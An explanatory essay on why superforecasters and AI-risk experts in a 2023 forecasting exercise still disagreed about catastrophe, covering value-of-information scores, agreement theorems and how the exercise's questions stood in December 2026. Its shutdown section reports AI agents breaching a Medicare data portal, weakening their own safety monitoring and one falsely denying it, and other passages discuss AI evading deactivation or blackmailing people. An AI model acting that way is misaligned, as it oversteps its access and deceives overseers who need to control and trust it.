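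Another approach is to keep the two groups' views separate. In an appendix, Rosenberg and colleagues combine one group's probabilities for each crux with the other group's expected changes of mind. On the dangerous-capabilities question, the median value of information for skeptics is about 120 times as high when calculated with the concerned group's probabilities as with the skeptics' own. In effect, the concerned group expects a result that would surprise the skeptics. The researchers see such differences as an opportunity to bet. The differences are probably also more useful than an average for understanding the dispute, because they show which side expects the other to be surprised.

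### Does the logarithmic scale do what it should?

The Forecasting Research Institute's *voivod*, a software package for calculating these scores, includes several versions of each measure, so using the logarithmic one is a choice. The logarithmic version gives extra weight to rare but large changes. Suppose someone's forecast is 20%, and the answer to either of two questions could change it. The first is equally likely to move it to 24% or 16%. The second has a 4% chance of moving it to 70%, and otherwise moves it to about 18%. Each would change the forecast by 4 points on average, but the second has about five times the value of information on the logarithmic measure. A government planning its budget might reasonably value the two questions equally, whereas someone looking for early warnings might prefer the second.

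The researchers used logarithms because they considered a change from 0.1% to 0.2% often more significant than one from 15% to 18%. But the divergence is 0.00017 for the first change and 0.0015 for the second, so the raw score treats the second as almost nine times as large. Logarithms still help, since squared differences in probability would make it 900 times as large. The percent of maximum puts the two changes in the intended order, because 0.00017 is about 5% of what someone at 0.1% could learn, while 0.0015 is less than 1% of what someone at 15% could. Anyone who shares the researchers' reason for using logarithms should therefore rely on the percentages rather than the raw scores.

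The cruxes still look weak despite this, as the figures for Blake and Yael show. The choice of scale matters more for ranking questions, but many of the ranks were unreliable anyway because each group had only eleven people. To test the ranks, Rosenberg and colleagues repeatedly drew random samples of eleven from each group, allowing the same person to appear more than once, and recalculated the scores. The concerned group's top few questions usually stayed near the top. The skeptics' top question scored higher than each of the others in about 75% of the samples, but the order of many lower-ranked questions was mostly noise.

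### Cruxes that come together

Participants judged each crux separately, but by 2030 they will know the answers to dozens of questions. Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that the events are probably related. For example, if evaluators find that AI seeks power, AI is also more likely to be able to write and release new AI software by itself. Someone who has learned the first may learn little more from the second, so twenty cruxes that would each remove 5% of a disagreement on their own won't necessarily remove all of it together.

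Two questions can also be worth more together than the sum of their separate values. Suppose a catastrophe will happen if and only if testers miss a dangerous fault and the company releases the system anyway. If each event has an independent 50% chance, the risk is 25%. Learning either answer alone gives 38% of the maximum value of information, but learning both gives 100%, more than twice as much. Dave's worry about the testers and the company had this form, so scoring its two cruxes one at a time would underrate both.

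This can be calculated, because the value of two answers is the value of the first plus the value of the second to someone who already knows the first. Getting the forecasts is harder, because ten yes-or-no questions have 1,024 possible combinations of answers, too many for anyone to think through carefully. The Forecasting Research Institute has tried a partial solution called conditional trees. Experts lay out questions as a simplified Bayesian network, a diagram of how the probability of each event depends on others. This keeps the number of forecasts manageable by leaving out most combinations, so the results depend on how well the experts choose which ones to keep.

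### Probabilities under deep ignorance

A more basic objection is that people know too little about AI catastrophe for a single probability to describe what they think. Lohn (2026) makes this case in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a paper for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University. Lohn imagines that you have seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. You have firm evidence for a star on one side in six, which Lohn calls a "Belief" of 1/6. Up to four sides could have a star, so its "Plausibility" is 4/6. The gap between the two exists because you haven't seen the other three sides. You might still put the probability of rolling a star at 1/3, based on the sides you have seen, but that single number leaves out the gap.

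Lohn would therefore ask experts for three numbers that add up to one: how certain they are that a catastrophe will happen, how certain they are that it won't, and how much they don't know. The probability is the first number divided by the sum of the first two. By this formula, the two groups in the 2023 exercise could have the same evidence for catastrophe and still arrive at different probabilities.

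| | Certain it will happen | Certain it won't | Ignorance | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptic | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 0.1% |
| Concerned participant | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 25% |

In this case they would disagree only about the evidence against catastrophe and about how much remains unknown, so looking for a crux in the arguments for catastrophe would be a waste of time. The numbers are hypothetical, and Lohn accepts that nobody can tell what the participants meant without asking them. Lohn also notes that the researchers behind the exercise have since called for giving more weight to alternatives to probability, including this one.

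Lohn admits that the alternative also has problems. When two experts are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe, their combined Belief can be anything from 3% to 32%, depending on what the analyst assumes about the rest of their views and which rule combines them. Some rules lead to paradoxes. People have also had much less practice estimating Belief and Plausibility than probability, and may be worse at it. Lohn mainly wants to communicate uncertainty better, and more accurate forecasts would be a bonus.

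Conditional forecasts also capture some of the ignorance that a single probability leaves out. Two people might both be at 25%, one relying on a long record of similar cases and the other mostly guessing. If they hear that evaluators have found dangerous capabilities, the first should barely move, while the second might go to 50%. The question therefore has a much higher value of information for the second person. This method works only if people can predict their own reactions, and only for the questions that someone thinks to ask. Lohn's three numbers would reveal the second person's ignorance without those questions, but Lohn gives no formula for how far a particular discovery would change those numbers, and anyone choosing between cruxes needs to know that.

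## Why did they still disagree when each understood the other?

By the end of May 2023, each group could repeat the other's main arguments, but answering the dangerous-capabilities question, the strongest convergent crux they had found for 2030, would remove only about 5% of a typical pair's disagreement. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore looked elsewhere for the cause, at what participants expected after 2030 and at how they judged evidence on any subject. Economists and philosophers have worked out when two people who understand each other should agree, which helps narrow down why these groups did not.

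### Different dates

The two groups agreed surprisingly closely in a survey about longer-term outcomes, which one participant had suggested. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance that "powerful AI" would exist by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. Powerful AI meant AI that thinks better than people do in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, as judged by a panel of economists.

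The groups disagreed about what would happen next. Survey participants estimated when AI would displace humans as the main force that determines the future and hold at least as much power over people as people had over other species in 2023. The median answer was 2045 among concerned participants and 2450 among skeptics. Three skeptics answered "never".

To find out what skeptics expected during those centuries, Rosenberg and colleagues read their explanations and called three of them. The skeptics compared AI to self-driving cars, which handled most driving long before they could handle all of it. They thought the last few percent of tasks might need people for a long time, and that physical skills would lag behind mental ones. Two said AI might run out of useful text to learn from, and that they would expect faster progress if it could learn from senses, as people do. The median skeptic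 gave a 20% chance that by 2100 powerful AI would exist but people would hardly use it, because of its cost or by choice, compared with the concerned group's median of 4%.

Concerned participants replied that AI as capable as a human researcher would speed up AI research, because it would work faster and more cheaply. They also thought it could manage without robots, since it could bribe or blackmail people into acting for it.

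The difference in dates matters a lot because the question about existential catastrophe stops at 2100, but a rough calculation suggests that it can't explain the whole gap. Suppose the concerned group's 20% comes from an 80% chance that AI displaces humans before 2100 and a 25% chance of catastrophe if it does. A skeptic who accepted the 25% but thought displacement this century only 10% likely would forecast 2.5%, about twenty times the skeptics' actual median of 0.12%. To reach that median through timing alone, the skeptic would need to put the chance of displacement this century at about 0.5%, which would be a very confident forecast for someone who is 90% sure that powerful AI will arrive in the same period. Most skeptics probably also thought that displacement would be less dangerous than the concerned group did.

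In one forum discussion, timing and danger turned out to be connected. Flint, a skeptic, thought extinction unlikely because AI would have to make an enormous effort to hunt down everyone. Pascal, from the concerned group, asked whether it would matter if AI could do this with less than 0.1% of its resources. Flint said it would, and Pascal said he would be less worried if he learned that it would always be hard. Pascal thought 0.1% would probably not be enough if AI made the world economy grow by 15% a year for 30 years, but probably would be if growth was 30% a year for more than 30 years. The question mattered to both of them, but nobody could answer it by 2030.

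### Agreement about a thousand years

The same survey covered a wider set of bad outcomes. Three were extinction caused deliberately by people using AI, deliberately by AI, or by accident. In the fourth, AI caused the population to fall below half its 2023 level. In the other two, life became miserable because people misused AI or because of AI itself. "Miserable" meant that people in the median country rated their lives below 4 out of 10. In 2020–2022, the median country was Bolivia, at 5.7.

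| When one of the six outcomes happens | Median concerned participant | Median skeptic |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not in the next thousand years | 60% | 70% |

Rosenberg and colleagues subtract the last row from 100% and get a 40% chance of a bad outcome from the concerned group's estimates and 30% from the skeptics'. The skeptics' other rows add up to 39.6%, which would put the two groups in almost perfect agreement. The skeptics' two totals differ because each row has its own median, which may come from a different person.

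Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that the skeptics expect similar dangers, but spread more evenly over time. Pascal had guessed that the concerned group saw this century as unusually dangerous, while the skeptics thought each of the next few about equally dangerous. His guess was partly right. The skeptics' medians work out to a risk of about 10% per century before 2100, 12% in the following century, and 2.4% per century after that. So they too expected most of the danger fairly early, but spread over two centuries.

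The forecasts allow a rough estimate of how much of the agreement comes from the longer period and how much from counting more kinds of disaster.

| Event | Concerned | Skeptics | Gap in points | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% | 19.9 | 208 |
| AI kills over 60% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 32% | 1% | 31 | 47 |
| Any of the six bad outcomes by 2100 | 35% | 7.6% | 27.4 | 6.5 |
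| Any of the six bad outcomes by 3023 | 40% | 30% | 10 | 1.6 |

Counting more kinds of disaster accounts for most of the narrowing when the gap between the groups is measured as a ratio of odds. It cuts that ratio from 208 to 6.5 with the deadline unchanged. In percentage points, however, it widens the gap, and only a later deadline narrows it.

The two groups also disagreed about which kind of disaster was more likely, which their answers to the wider question don't show. The survey asked separately about each outcome before 2100. The skeptics' medians for the three kinds of extinction add up to about 0.06%, and their medians for the two kinds of misery add up to 6.5%. The concerned group's medians were about 15.5% for extinction and 3% for misery. The skeptics thought the most likely bad outcome was people using AI to do great harm, for example by building a worldwide surveillance state.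 Someone who mainly fears a dictator using AI may want very different precautions from someone who mainly fears AI itself.

The survey didn't ask which outcomes people expected after 2100, so it's unclear whether the skeptics expected the same catastrophe as the concerned group, only later, or a different one. Blake gave an AI catastrophe by 2100 a 0.2% chance, and mentioned that he had given human extinction by 2200 a 4% chance on another platform. That fits a later catastrophe, although he didn't say how much of the 4% was due to AI.

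The commenter who thought extinction much less likely than other extremely bad outcomes found the focus on it confusing and possibly misleading. The table partly supports this objection, since how far apart the groups seem depends on which outcome is chosen. But even on the question about 60% of humanity, the groups' odds differed by a factor of 47. The same commenter asked whether AI would have "displaced" humans if people chose to follow the advice of trustworthy AI systems, or slowly merged with machines. Some skeptics expected such a merger, so their late dates may partly reflect how they read the question.

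### Two ways of multiplying

Three skeptics said they disagreed with the other side mainly because many separate things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out. Teshi, a concerned participant, noticed that his own side made the reverse argument, that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive. He called these styles of reasoning "default-success" and "default-failure".

Both lead naturally to roughly the forecasts people gave. A skeptic might list five steps to extinction by 2100. AI would have to become far more capable than people, acquire goals that conflict with human survival, escape control, find a way to kill everyone, and do it in time. If each step has a 25% chance given the ones before it, the chance of all five is 0.25⁵, or about 0.1%.

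A concerned participant might list five requirements for survival. Researchers must learn how to give AI safe goals, companies must use what the researchers learn, governments must restrain reckless developers, security teams must prevent theft of the systems, and somebody must notice mistakes in time. If each has a 95% chance, the chance of all five is 0.95⁵, or 77%, which leaves a 23% risk. Both sets of numbers are invented, but neither seems extreme, and their results are close to the two groups' medians.

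The chances of extinction and survival have to add up to 100%, so at least one of these calculations must be wrong. The skeptic may have set the probabilities of the later steps too low, because an AI capable enough to escape control is probably also good at finding ways to kill people. If each of the last four steps has a 70% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of extinction rises from 0.1% to 6%. There may also be routes to extinction that skip some of the steps.

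In the concerned participant's calculation, any single failure is fatal, but a strong government could perhaps make up for careless companies. The table keeps the same five safeguards, each 95% reliable and independent of the others, and varies only how many must fail before humanity dies out.

| Safeguards that must fail | Risk of extinction |
|---|---|
| One | 23% |
| Two | 2.3% |
| Three | 0.12% |

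Two people could agree on every safeguard and still end up as far apart as the groups did if they disagree about how much one safeguard can make up for another. A race between countries could weaken several safeguards at once, so the failures probably wouldn't be independent, and this dependence would raise the lower figures.

It's less clear that these calculations produced anyone's forecast. The skeptic who worked through such a series of steps mostly ignored the result. People may choose a number intuitively and then describe it with whichever style of calculation fits. Yael, a concerned participant, saw both sides of the argument, but that didn't settle whether to multiply the probabilities of the steps to extinction or of the steps to survival. In the final survey, Yael wrote that extinction "looks conjunctive", meaning that many things would have to happen together, and wrote the same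 about survival.

### Theory and precedent

Which list a person starts from depends on what they think normally happens. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. For skeptics, it was the claim that humanity would die out within a lifetime after surviving for hundreds of thousands of years. For the concerned group, it was the claim that humanity would live safely alongside something much smarter.

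The two sides cited different precedents. Skeptics pointed to the slow adoption of new technology and to earlier scares, such as the fear that computers would fail in the year 2000. The concerned group pointed to the many large mammals that died out after humans arrived. Forecasters call such a set of similar cases a reference class, and usually start from how often the event they are predicting happened in it. That works well for elections, which have many similar cases, but there is no record of what happens when machines overtake people. Some of the concerned group therefore put less weight on precedents and more on arguments about how AI works.

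Skeptics distrusted those arguments. Gus said he had spent enough time on thought experiments at college to be highly skeptical of them. Dean complained that a paper on AI risk left out equally plausible scenarios that didn't fit its position, and gave no evidence of AI behaving as feared. Their opponents knew this was a weakness. Stella, from the concerned group, summarized the skeptics' case as being that long arguments built on vague concepts such as "intelligence" are often wrong.

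In a recorded call with Blake, Wesley, who was from the concerned group, compared humanity to a driver whose accelerator is stuck. The driver is still steering and hasn't crashed, but has less and less time to react. Wesley couldn't say how the crash would happen but was fairly sure it would. Blake wouldn't have been surprised by a crash, but he thought Wesley was predicting one on a short stretch of the road, between mile 1 and mile 1.1. He suspected that people focused on 2100 because it is about one lifetime away.

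When Wesley then asked about safeguards, Blake said the present ones didn't look sufficient and he didn't know whether people would invent better ones in time. Wesley couldn't see how anyone could believe that and still put the risk at about one in a thousand. The moderator suggested that Blake was leaving room for millions of possibilities nobody had thought of. Wesley asked, "Why does the complexity save you?" He thought most ways of arranging the world have no people in them, so he saw no reason to expect the unknown possibilities to be good.

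Both had followed the argument well enough to trace their disagreement to whether humanity survives by default, but they ran out of time there. Wesley thought most of their disagreements couldn't be turned into forecasting questions.

Different standards of evidence probably explain more of the disagreement than timing does, and they also fit what skeptics said would change their forecasts. Gus and Kim would both have raised their forecasts to 5% after a "yes" on the dangerous-capabilities question, although neither had been persuaded by arguments that AI would develop such abilities. But 5% is well below 20%, so even a demonstration would have left them much less worried than their opponents. Rosenberg and colleagues don't know whether the skeptics also distrust theoretical arguments on other subjects. If the skeptics accept such arguments elsewhere, they may be objecting to these particular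 ones.

### Causes, forecasts and values

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) looked for the source of the disagreement in what people say in public. They used the Lex Fridman podcast, a series of long interviews, many with AI researchers and executives. They have since extended their data, which now cover almost all of the first 493 episodes, from April 2018 to March 2026.

Language models did most of the reading. Two models separately summarized what each guest said about the effects of AI, then broke it down into conclusions and supporting premises. A third model compared their work and made the final decision. The models sorted the premises into five types: current facts, forecasts, claims about cause and effect, definitions, and value judgments. They also added premises that a guest's argument needed but the guest never stated.

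On existential risk, this produced 87 optimistic conclusions and 106 pessimistic ones. The models compared each optimistic conclusion with each pessimistic one, except pairs from the same guest, and found that 7,526 of the 9,182 pairs conflicted. For each conflict, they looked for "root" disagreements, which would remain even if the two guests settled everything else.

| Type of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
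|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Guests talked mostly about facts, but most of their disagreements were about causes and forecasts. For example, the AI researchers Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, both regarded extinction as unacceptable, but they disagreed about whether AI would improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up and whether anyone could recover from a serious failure.

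Koçak and colleagues sum up the dispute as one between design and emergence. Optimists see AI as something people build and can therefore anticipate and control, while pessimists see it as a process whose abilities and failures go beyond what its makers can foresee. The abstract of an earlier version of *Why They Disagree* also links the dispute to different views of the limits of human reason.

The 2023 participants had a similar disagreement about what AI would want. One skeptic expected AI to absorb human values because people would train it on human data and choose its goals and restrictions. Stella answered that a system can imitate people without sharing their motives, just as a person can predict what an animal will do without thinking like the animal. Understanding each other's position couldn't settle this because the systems they were arguing about didn't exist yet.

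Guests in the podcast study mostly weren't answering each other, and a real conversation might have removed some conflicts and created others. Two doctoral students checked 200 of the arguments that the models extracted from individual guests and accepted 196 without reservation, but checking those is easier than deciding where two guests disagree. The researchers also used their own judgment to match the optimists' explanations with the pessimists', so "design versus emergence" is partly their interpretation.

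The finding about values is fairly convincing, because the same method revealed more disagreement over values when guests discussed AI companions and argued about whether a relationship with a machine is worth having. Koçak and colleagues also cite the 2023 exercise as independent support, but it is weaker evidence than they suggest. Its organizers asked for probabilities, so disagreements about values were unlikely to show up. The comments participants volunteered do support the finding, though. One skeptic wrote that policies should be the same whether the chance of losing 60% of humanity is 1% or 25%.

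### When rational people have to agree

If a dispute is about causes and forecasts, two reasonable people should be able to learn from each other's estimates. In 1976 Robert Aumann proved that two people's estimates must be equal under two conditions. The first is that they have a common prior, which means that they would give the same probability to everything if they had the same information. *Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* (2015) calls such people "like-minded". The second is that their present estimates are common knowledge, so that each knows the other's estimate, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end.

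The proof starts with all the situations that are still possible given what is common knowledge. In each of them, the first person's estimate is q₁, whatever private information they have. The probability of the event across all these situations is an average of those estimates, so it is also q₁. The same argument for the second person gives q₂. Because both people start from the same prior, this is the same probability, so q₁ equals q₂.

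For example, suppose Carol and Dave both start with a 10% estimate of disaster, and each learns one thing the other doesn't know. Dave's alarming news triples the odds, which raises his estimate to 25%. Carol's reassuring news divides the odds by three, which lowers hers to 3.6%. When they tell each other their estimates, each can work out what kind of news the other had. The two pieces of news cancel out, so both return to 10% without discussing the news itself.

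Reaching agreement usually takes several rounds, because an estimate rarely reveals all the information behind it. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) describes John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis's 1982 proof that people with a common prior who keep announcing their updated estimates will end up agreeing. Approximate agreement takes surprisingly few messages. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025) explains that the number depends on how close the two people want their estimates to be and how sure they want to be of getting that close, not on how complicated the subject is.

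The 2023 participants were still far from agreement after two months, so at least one of the theorem's conditions must have failed. Not knowing each other's estimates probably wasn't the cause, because participants could see other people's forecasts on the platform and the theorem doesn't need perfect common knowledge. *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems* (2026) proves that large disagreements remain impossible when common knowledge is only approximate. It also shows that if people know only the range in which each other's estimates lie, those ranges have to overlap. At the end of the exercise, the skeptics' forecasts went up to 2% and the concerned group's began at 2.4%.

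That leaves the assumptions that both people share a prior, and that each updates rationally and trusts the other to do so. Rosenberg and colleagues say the groups started with different priors and got little new evidence from discussion. The groups also didn't trust each other's reasoning. For instance, the median skeptic wouldn't have changed their forecast if several respected AI safety researchers had halved theirs. Carol and Dave could learn from each other only because each assumed the other had good reasons.

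In *The Complexity of Agreement*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asks why people's priors differ in the first place. If two people's priors differ because they have had different experiences, then those "priors" are really conclusions drawn from experience, and the theorem applies again to the priors they held before it. A superforecaster has spent years watching dramatic predictions fail, while an AI researcher has spent years watching AI do things that experts had called distant. Each could in principle treat the other's instincts as evidence about what those years were like. But neither can convey years of experience in a forum post, and an hour-long call conveys little more.

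### Peers and deep disagreements

Philosophers have argued for decades about how to respond when an epistemic peer, someone equally well informed and equally good at reasoning, disagrees with you. In David Christensen's example, two friends split a restaurant bill evenly and each work out the share in their heads. One gets $43 and the other $45. Christensen argues that if they are usually equally reliable, each should become much less confident rather than assume the other made the mistake. Thomas Kelly has argued against always meeting halfway, because the person who judged the evidence correctly has better grounds for their view.

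If the 2023 groups had met halfway between 20% and 0.12%, they would have arrived at about 10% by averaging the percentages, or 1.7% by averaging the log odds. Either would have been a large change for at least one side.

Hardly anyone gave the other side's opinion equal weight, and they had some justification. Adam Elga, who favors doing so with peers, points out that people who disagree about a messy subject such as abortion usually disagree about many related questions. Each therefore thinks the other is wrong about a lot, and so isn't a peer. The same was true in 2023, when the concerned group knew more about AI, the skeptics had better forecasting records, and each side could think its own kind of skill was the one that mattered. Nobody has a record of forecasting AI catastrophes that could show which side was right.

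Taking opponents seriously can even push forecasts apart. One skeptic, James, said his forecast was low partly because safety researchers' forecasts were high. He reasoned that worried people work on the problem and are likely to make progress. If he had persuaded them to worry less, he would have had a reason to raise his own forecast.

Robert Fogelin gave a more pessimistic account in *The Logic of Deep Disagreements* (1985). He thought that arguments work only when people share enough background beliefs to agree on what counts as a good reason. When they dispute those beliefs, as he thought people do over abortion, more argument can't settle the matter, even if both sides are sensible and well informed. They may still persuade each other by means other than argument.

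Blake and Wesley's call fits this description well. They were arguing about what to assume when the evidence runs out, and neither could offer the other a reason that didn't already depend on the answer. The 2023 dispute as a whole looks more like an ordinary disagreement that contains a deep one. The groups agreed on the rules of probability, on powerful AI by 2100 and on many of the facts. Most skeptics could also name a discovery that would make them more worried, which people in a deep disagreement in Fogelin's sense shouldn't be able to do.

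### Motives, friends and temperament

Some of the causes may have nothing to do with evidence. Rosenberg and colleagues mention research on motivated reasoning, the tendency to find arguments for what one already wants to believe, but they didn't measure it. Someone who has built a career on preventing an AI catastrophe has a reason to think one is likely, and someone with a reputation for sober forecasts has a reason not to sound alarmist. Because both sides had possible motives, motivated reasoning could explain why people didn't change their views, but not who was wrong. The report used aliases, which removed some of the public pressure, and people still barely changed their views.

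Social ties may also help explain the disagreement. Blake complained that the concerned group spent too much time among people who thought alike, and many of its members did come from one network. Both groups said they would learn more from a change of mind among people they respected than from almost any other event before 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants would more likely treat such a change as a sign of new evidence than simply conform. The exercise can't distinguish between these explanations because both would produce the same forecasts. Researchers could try to separate them by showing people new evidence and telling only some of them how their colleagues had reacted.

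The evidence on personality is even weaker. Skeptics spent longer on each question, met more deadlines and answered more emails, which led Rosenberg and colleagues to suggest that they might be more conscientious. Some early reviewers guessed that the concerned group would score higher on openness to experience. But nobody gave the participants a personality test. The Institute had also picked the skeptics for their work in the 2022 tournament, which would tend to select people who meet deadlines, regardless of their views on AI.

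## Which of the 2023 cruxes have been settled, and did anyone move?

Of the eight 2023 questions in the table below, one has clearly resolved "yes". Two more are open to dispute because of their wording. The other five were still "no" in December 2026, but most of them run until 2030, so their answers could change.

| Question from 2023 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Will AI solve one of a list of famous mathematical problems? | Met |
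| Will AI reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code? | Disputed |
| Will a developer try to disable an expensive AI system after it seeks power? | Disputed |
| Will evaluators find the three abilities in the dangerous-capabilities question? | Not met, going by the conclusions of METR, an evaluation group |
| Will the US government require testing before deployment? | Not met |
| Will an enforced international agreement pause AI research for six months? | Not met |
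| Will three of five named alignment researchers say their estimate of the risk has halved? | Not met |
| Will the median superforecaster from the 2022 tournament put the risk at 5% or more? | Depends on a survey in 2030 |

It is harder to say whether anyone changed their mind, because later surveys mostly had different participants. Superforecasters in general now expect much more of AI than they did even in mid-2025, but there is little evidence of how much this has changed their estimates of the risk of catastrophe.

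### A famous problem in mathematics

The mathematics question was whether, by 2030, an AI system would be responsible for solving an unsolved Millennium Prize problem (each carries a $1 million prize), an unsolved problem from David Hilbert's 1900 list, or the Collatz conjecture. Rosenberg and colleagues counted an AI system as responsible if a panel of Open Philanthropy researchers judged that prompts to it had produced the key pieces of the solution.

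On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium problems. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the computer-checked proof shows that they can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) that about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours. In November, AI also helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, which is on both Hilbert's list and the Millennium list.

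The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster disputes the credit for the first result, saying OpenAI took up the method after hearing about Buckmaster's unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. The dispute probably doesn't affect the verdict, because the 2023 wording doesn't require the AI to have had the idea unaided, and the Riemann hypothesis would count anyway. The panel would have found it much harder to judge who deserved the credit. If the question had been whether AI would win a Millennium Prize, it would still be open, because the Clay Mathematics Institute waits at least two years after publication before awarding one.

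Experts hadn't expected this so soon. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In August and September 2025, LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked 277 experts whether AI would solve a Millennium problem or substantially help solve one. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave this a 60% chance by 2040, but it happened within about a year of the survey.

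Even so, this "yes" may do little to resolve the dispute over catastrophe. Rosenberg and colleagues found that progress in many AI capabilities was not a strong crux, even though people often argued about it.

### Ten thousand lines without a bug

The coding question was whether, by the start of 2030, an AI could "reliably construct bug-free code" of more than 10,000 lines. METR, the evaluation group named in the dangerous-capabilities question, published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* in November 2026. METR found that public models could complete tasks that would take a skilled person up to 27 hours, and that they usually matched or beat the skilled people it tested on coding and optimization.

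But 27 hours is the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time, and that rate is too low to call reliable. FrontierCode 2.0, a test from the coding company Cognition, grades AI-written changes to software on whether the project's maintainer would accept them. The best score in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) was 49.1%.

The answer may already be yes for computer-checked proofs, which are a kind of code. In *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the company Axiom Math announced a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, a human proof of about 15,000 pages. Dozens of AI agents, directed by the company's staff, wrote it in 24 days. It must be far longer than 10,000 lines, and the checker rejects any step that doesn't follow. Someone who had bet on "no" could fairly reply that most software has no such checker,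 and that the question was meant to cover ordinary programming.

"Bug-free" is also a standard that few professional programmers could meet over 10,000 lines of code. If the question had been whether AI would make no more mistakes than a professional, the answer would be much closer to "yes".

### Shutdown after power-seeking

The question about shutdown has two conditions. An AI system that cost at least $10 million to develop must autonomously show at least one of seven kinds of "power-seeking behavior", and its developer must then try to disable or destroy it. The seven include hacking, manipulating people, taking large amounts of computing power, and getting around attempts to curtail the system's activities.

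The first part has almost certainly happened. By October 16, 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). One agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026). In two cases, agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring, and one of them then falsely denied doing so (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026).

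Whether the second part has happened depends on what counts as "an AI system". If a single running agent counts, it might be enough that OpenAI presumably stopped the agents involved. If the system is the whole model, OpenAI would have to try to withdraw the model itself. OpenAI also responded by changing how it trains models. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), a daily list of AI news, records that in October the company stopped training its frontier models on the live internet, citing "significant risks". This limits the training of future models but doesn't disable an existing one.

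The wording also requires only that the shutdown come after the behavior, not because of it. AI companies regularly retire old models, so a strict reader could answer "yes" when OpenAI replaces one of these models with a better one, although the participants surely had something more dramatic in mind.

Rosenberg and colleagues describe a related problem, which Alex Lawsen pointed out to them. Suppose the question is whether an AI will resist being shut down. A person who expects dangerous AI may imagine a system holding out against a powerful government, while a person who doesn't may imagine a minor incident that only technically counts. They will give very different conditional forecasts, even if they would react the same way to any particular event. The monitoring cases fall between those two pictures. OpenAI said the agents' behavior might be "benign" over-persistence, but also that it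 had no satisfying explanation. So a skeptic could accept that the first part of the question has come true and see no reason to worry more.

### What evaluators have concluded about dangerous capabilities

The dangerous-capabilities question resolves "yes" if METR or a project with similar aims concludes by December 31, 2030 that the most advanced models can devise effective strategies for replicating themselves, acquiring resources, and evading deactivation "in the wild". The models must show these abilities in real conditions or a close simulation, and the evaluators decide for themselves what counts as effective. If evaluators disagree, a panel tries to determine what most of them believe.

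METR's recent conclusions fall short of that. In October 2026 it reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited. METR therefore probably didn't believe that the models could already spread, support themselves and avoid being switched off.

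The question is about what evaluators conclude, so an incident such as the Medicare breach can't settle it. The wording is also less demanding about replication than about the other two abilities. An AI needs only a detailed plan that could work for copying itself, but it must succeed at acquiring resources and avoiding deactivation. Avoiding deactivation is the vaguest of the three. It could mean having a spare copy running elsewhere, or it could mean hiding on somebody else's well-protected computers, which would be far harder. Evaluators who chose different meanings could reach opposite answers about the same model.

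METR also thought Anthropic's evidence was "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and the title of its November report includes a warning that capabilities are becoming harder to measure. These doubts weaken the crux, because the convergence expected between Blake and Yael depended entirely on a "no" reassuring Yael. If Yael suspects that the tests are missing something, a "no" will be less reassuring, and the two will stay further apart than the 2023 calculation implied.

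### Testing laws and a pause

The question on testing was whether, by 2030, the US government would implement regulation "requiring testing of AI systems before they are deployed". Congress has passed no such law for frontier AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) describes three major proposals as of December 4, none of them law. One, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before the release of an advanced model.

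The wording here is too loose because it doesn't say which AI systems the rule must cover. The Food and Drug Administration was already reviewing many medical devices that contain AI before they went on sale, so on a literal reading the answer might have been "yes" before anyone made a forecast. Participants obviously meant a more general rule. On that reading, the median skeptic's 10% looks better so far than the median concerned participant's 80%, with four years left.

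On June 12, 2026, the government also suspended all foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Forecasting Research Institute had just asked LEAP's panel when the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The institute decided that the suspension didn't count, because the models had already been released. The median expert and the median superforecaster had both given a 50% chance of such a restriction by 2030.

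The pause question requires "enforced international agreements" that stop or pause AI capabilities research for at least six months. Nothing close to this exists. Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security in November 2026, but The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) notes that it sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and that neither the United States nor China signed. The nearest thing to a pause is Anthropic's decision to delay training its next model by at least six weeks, which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The delay was voluntary, and smaller-scale research continues.

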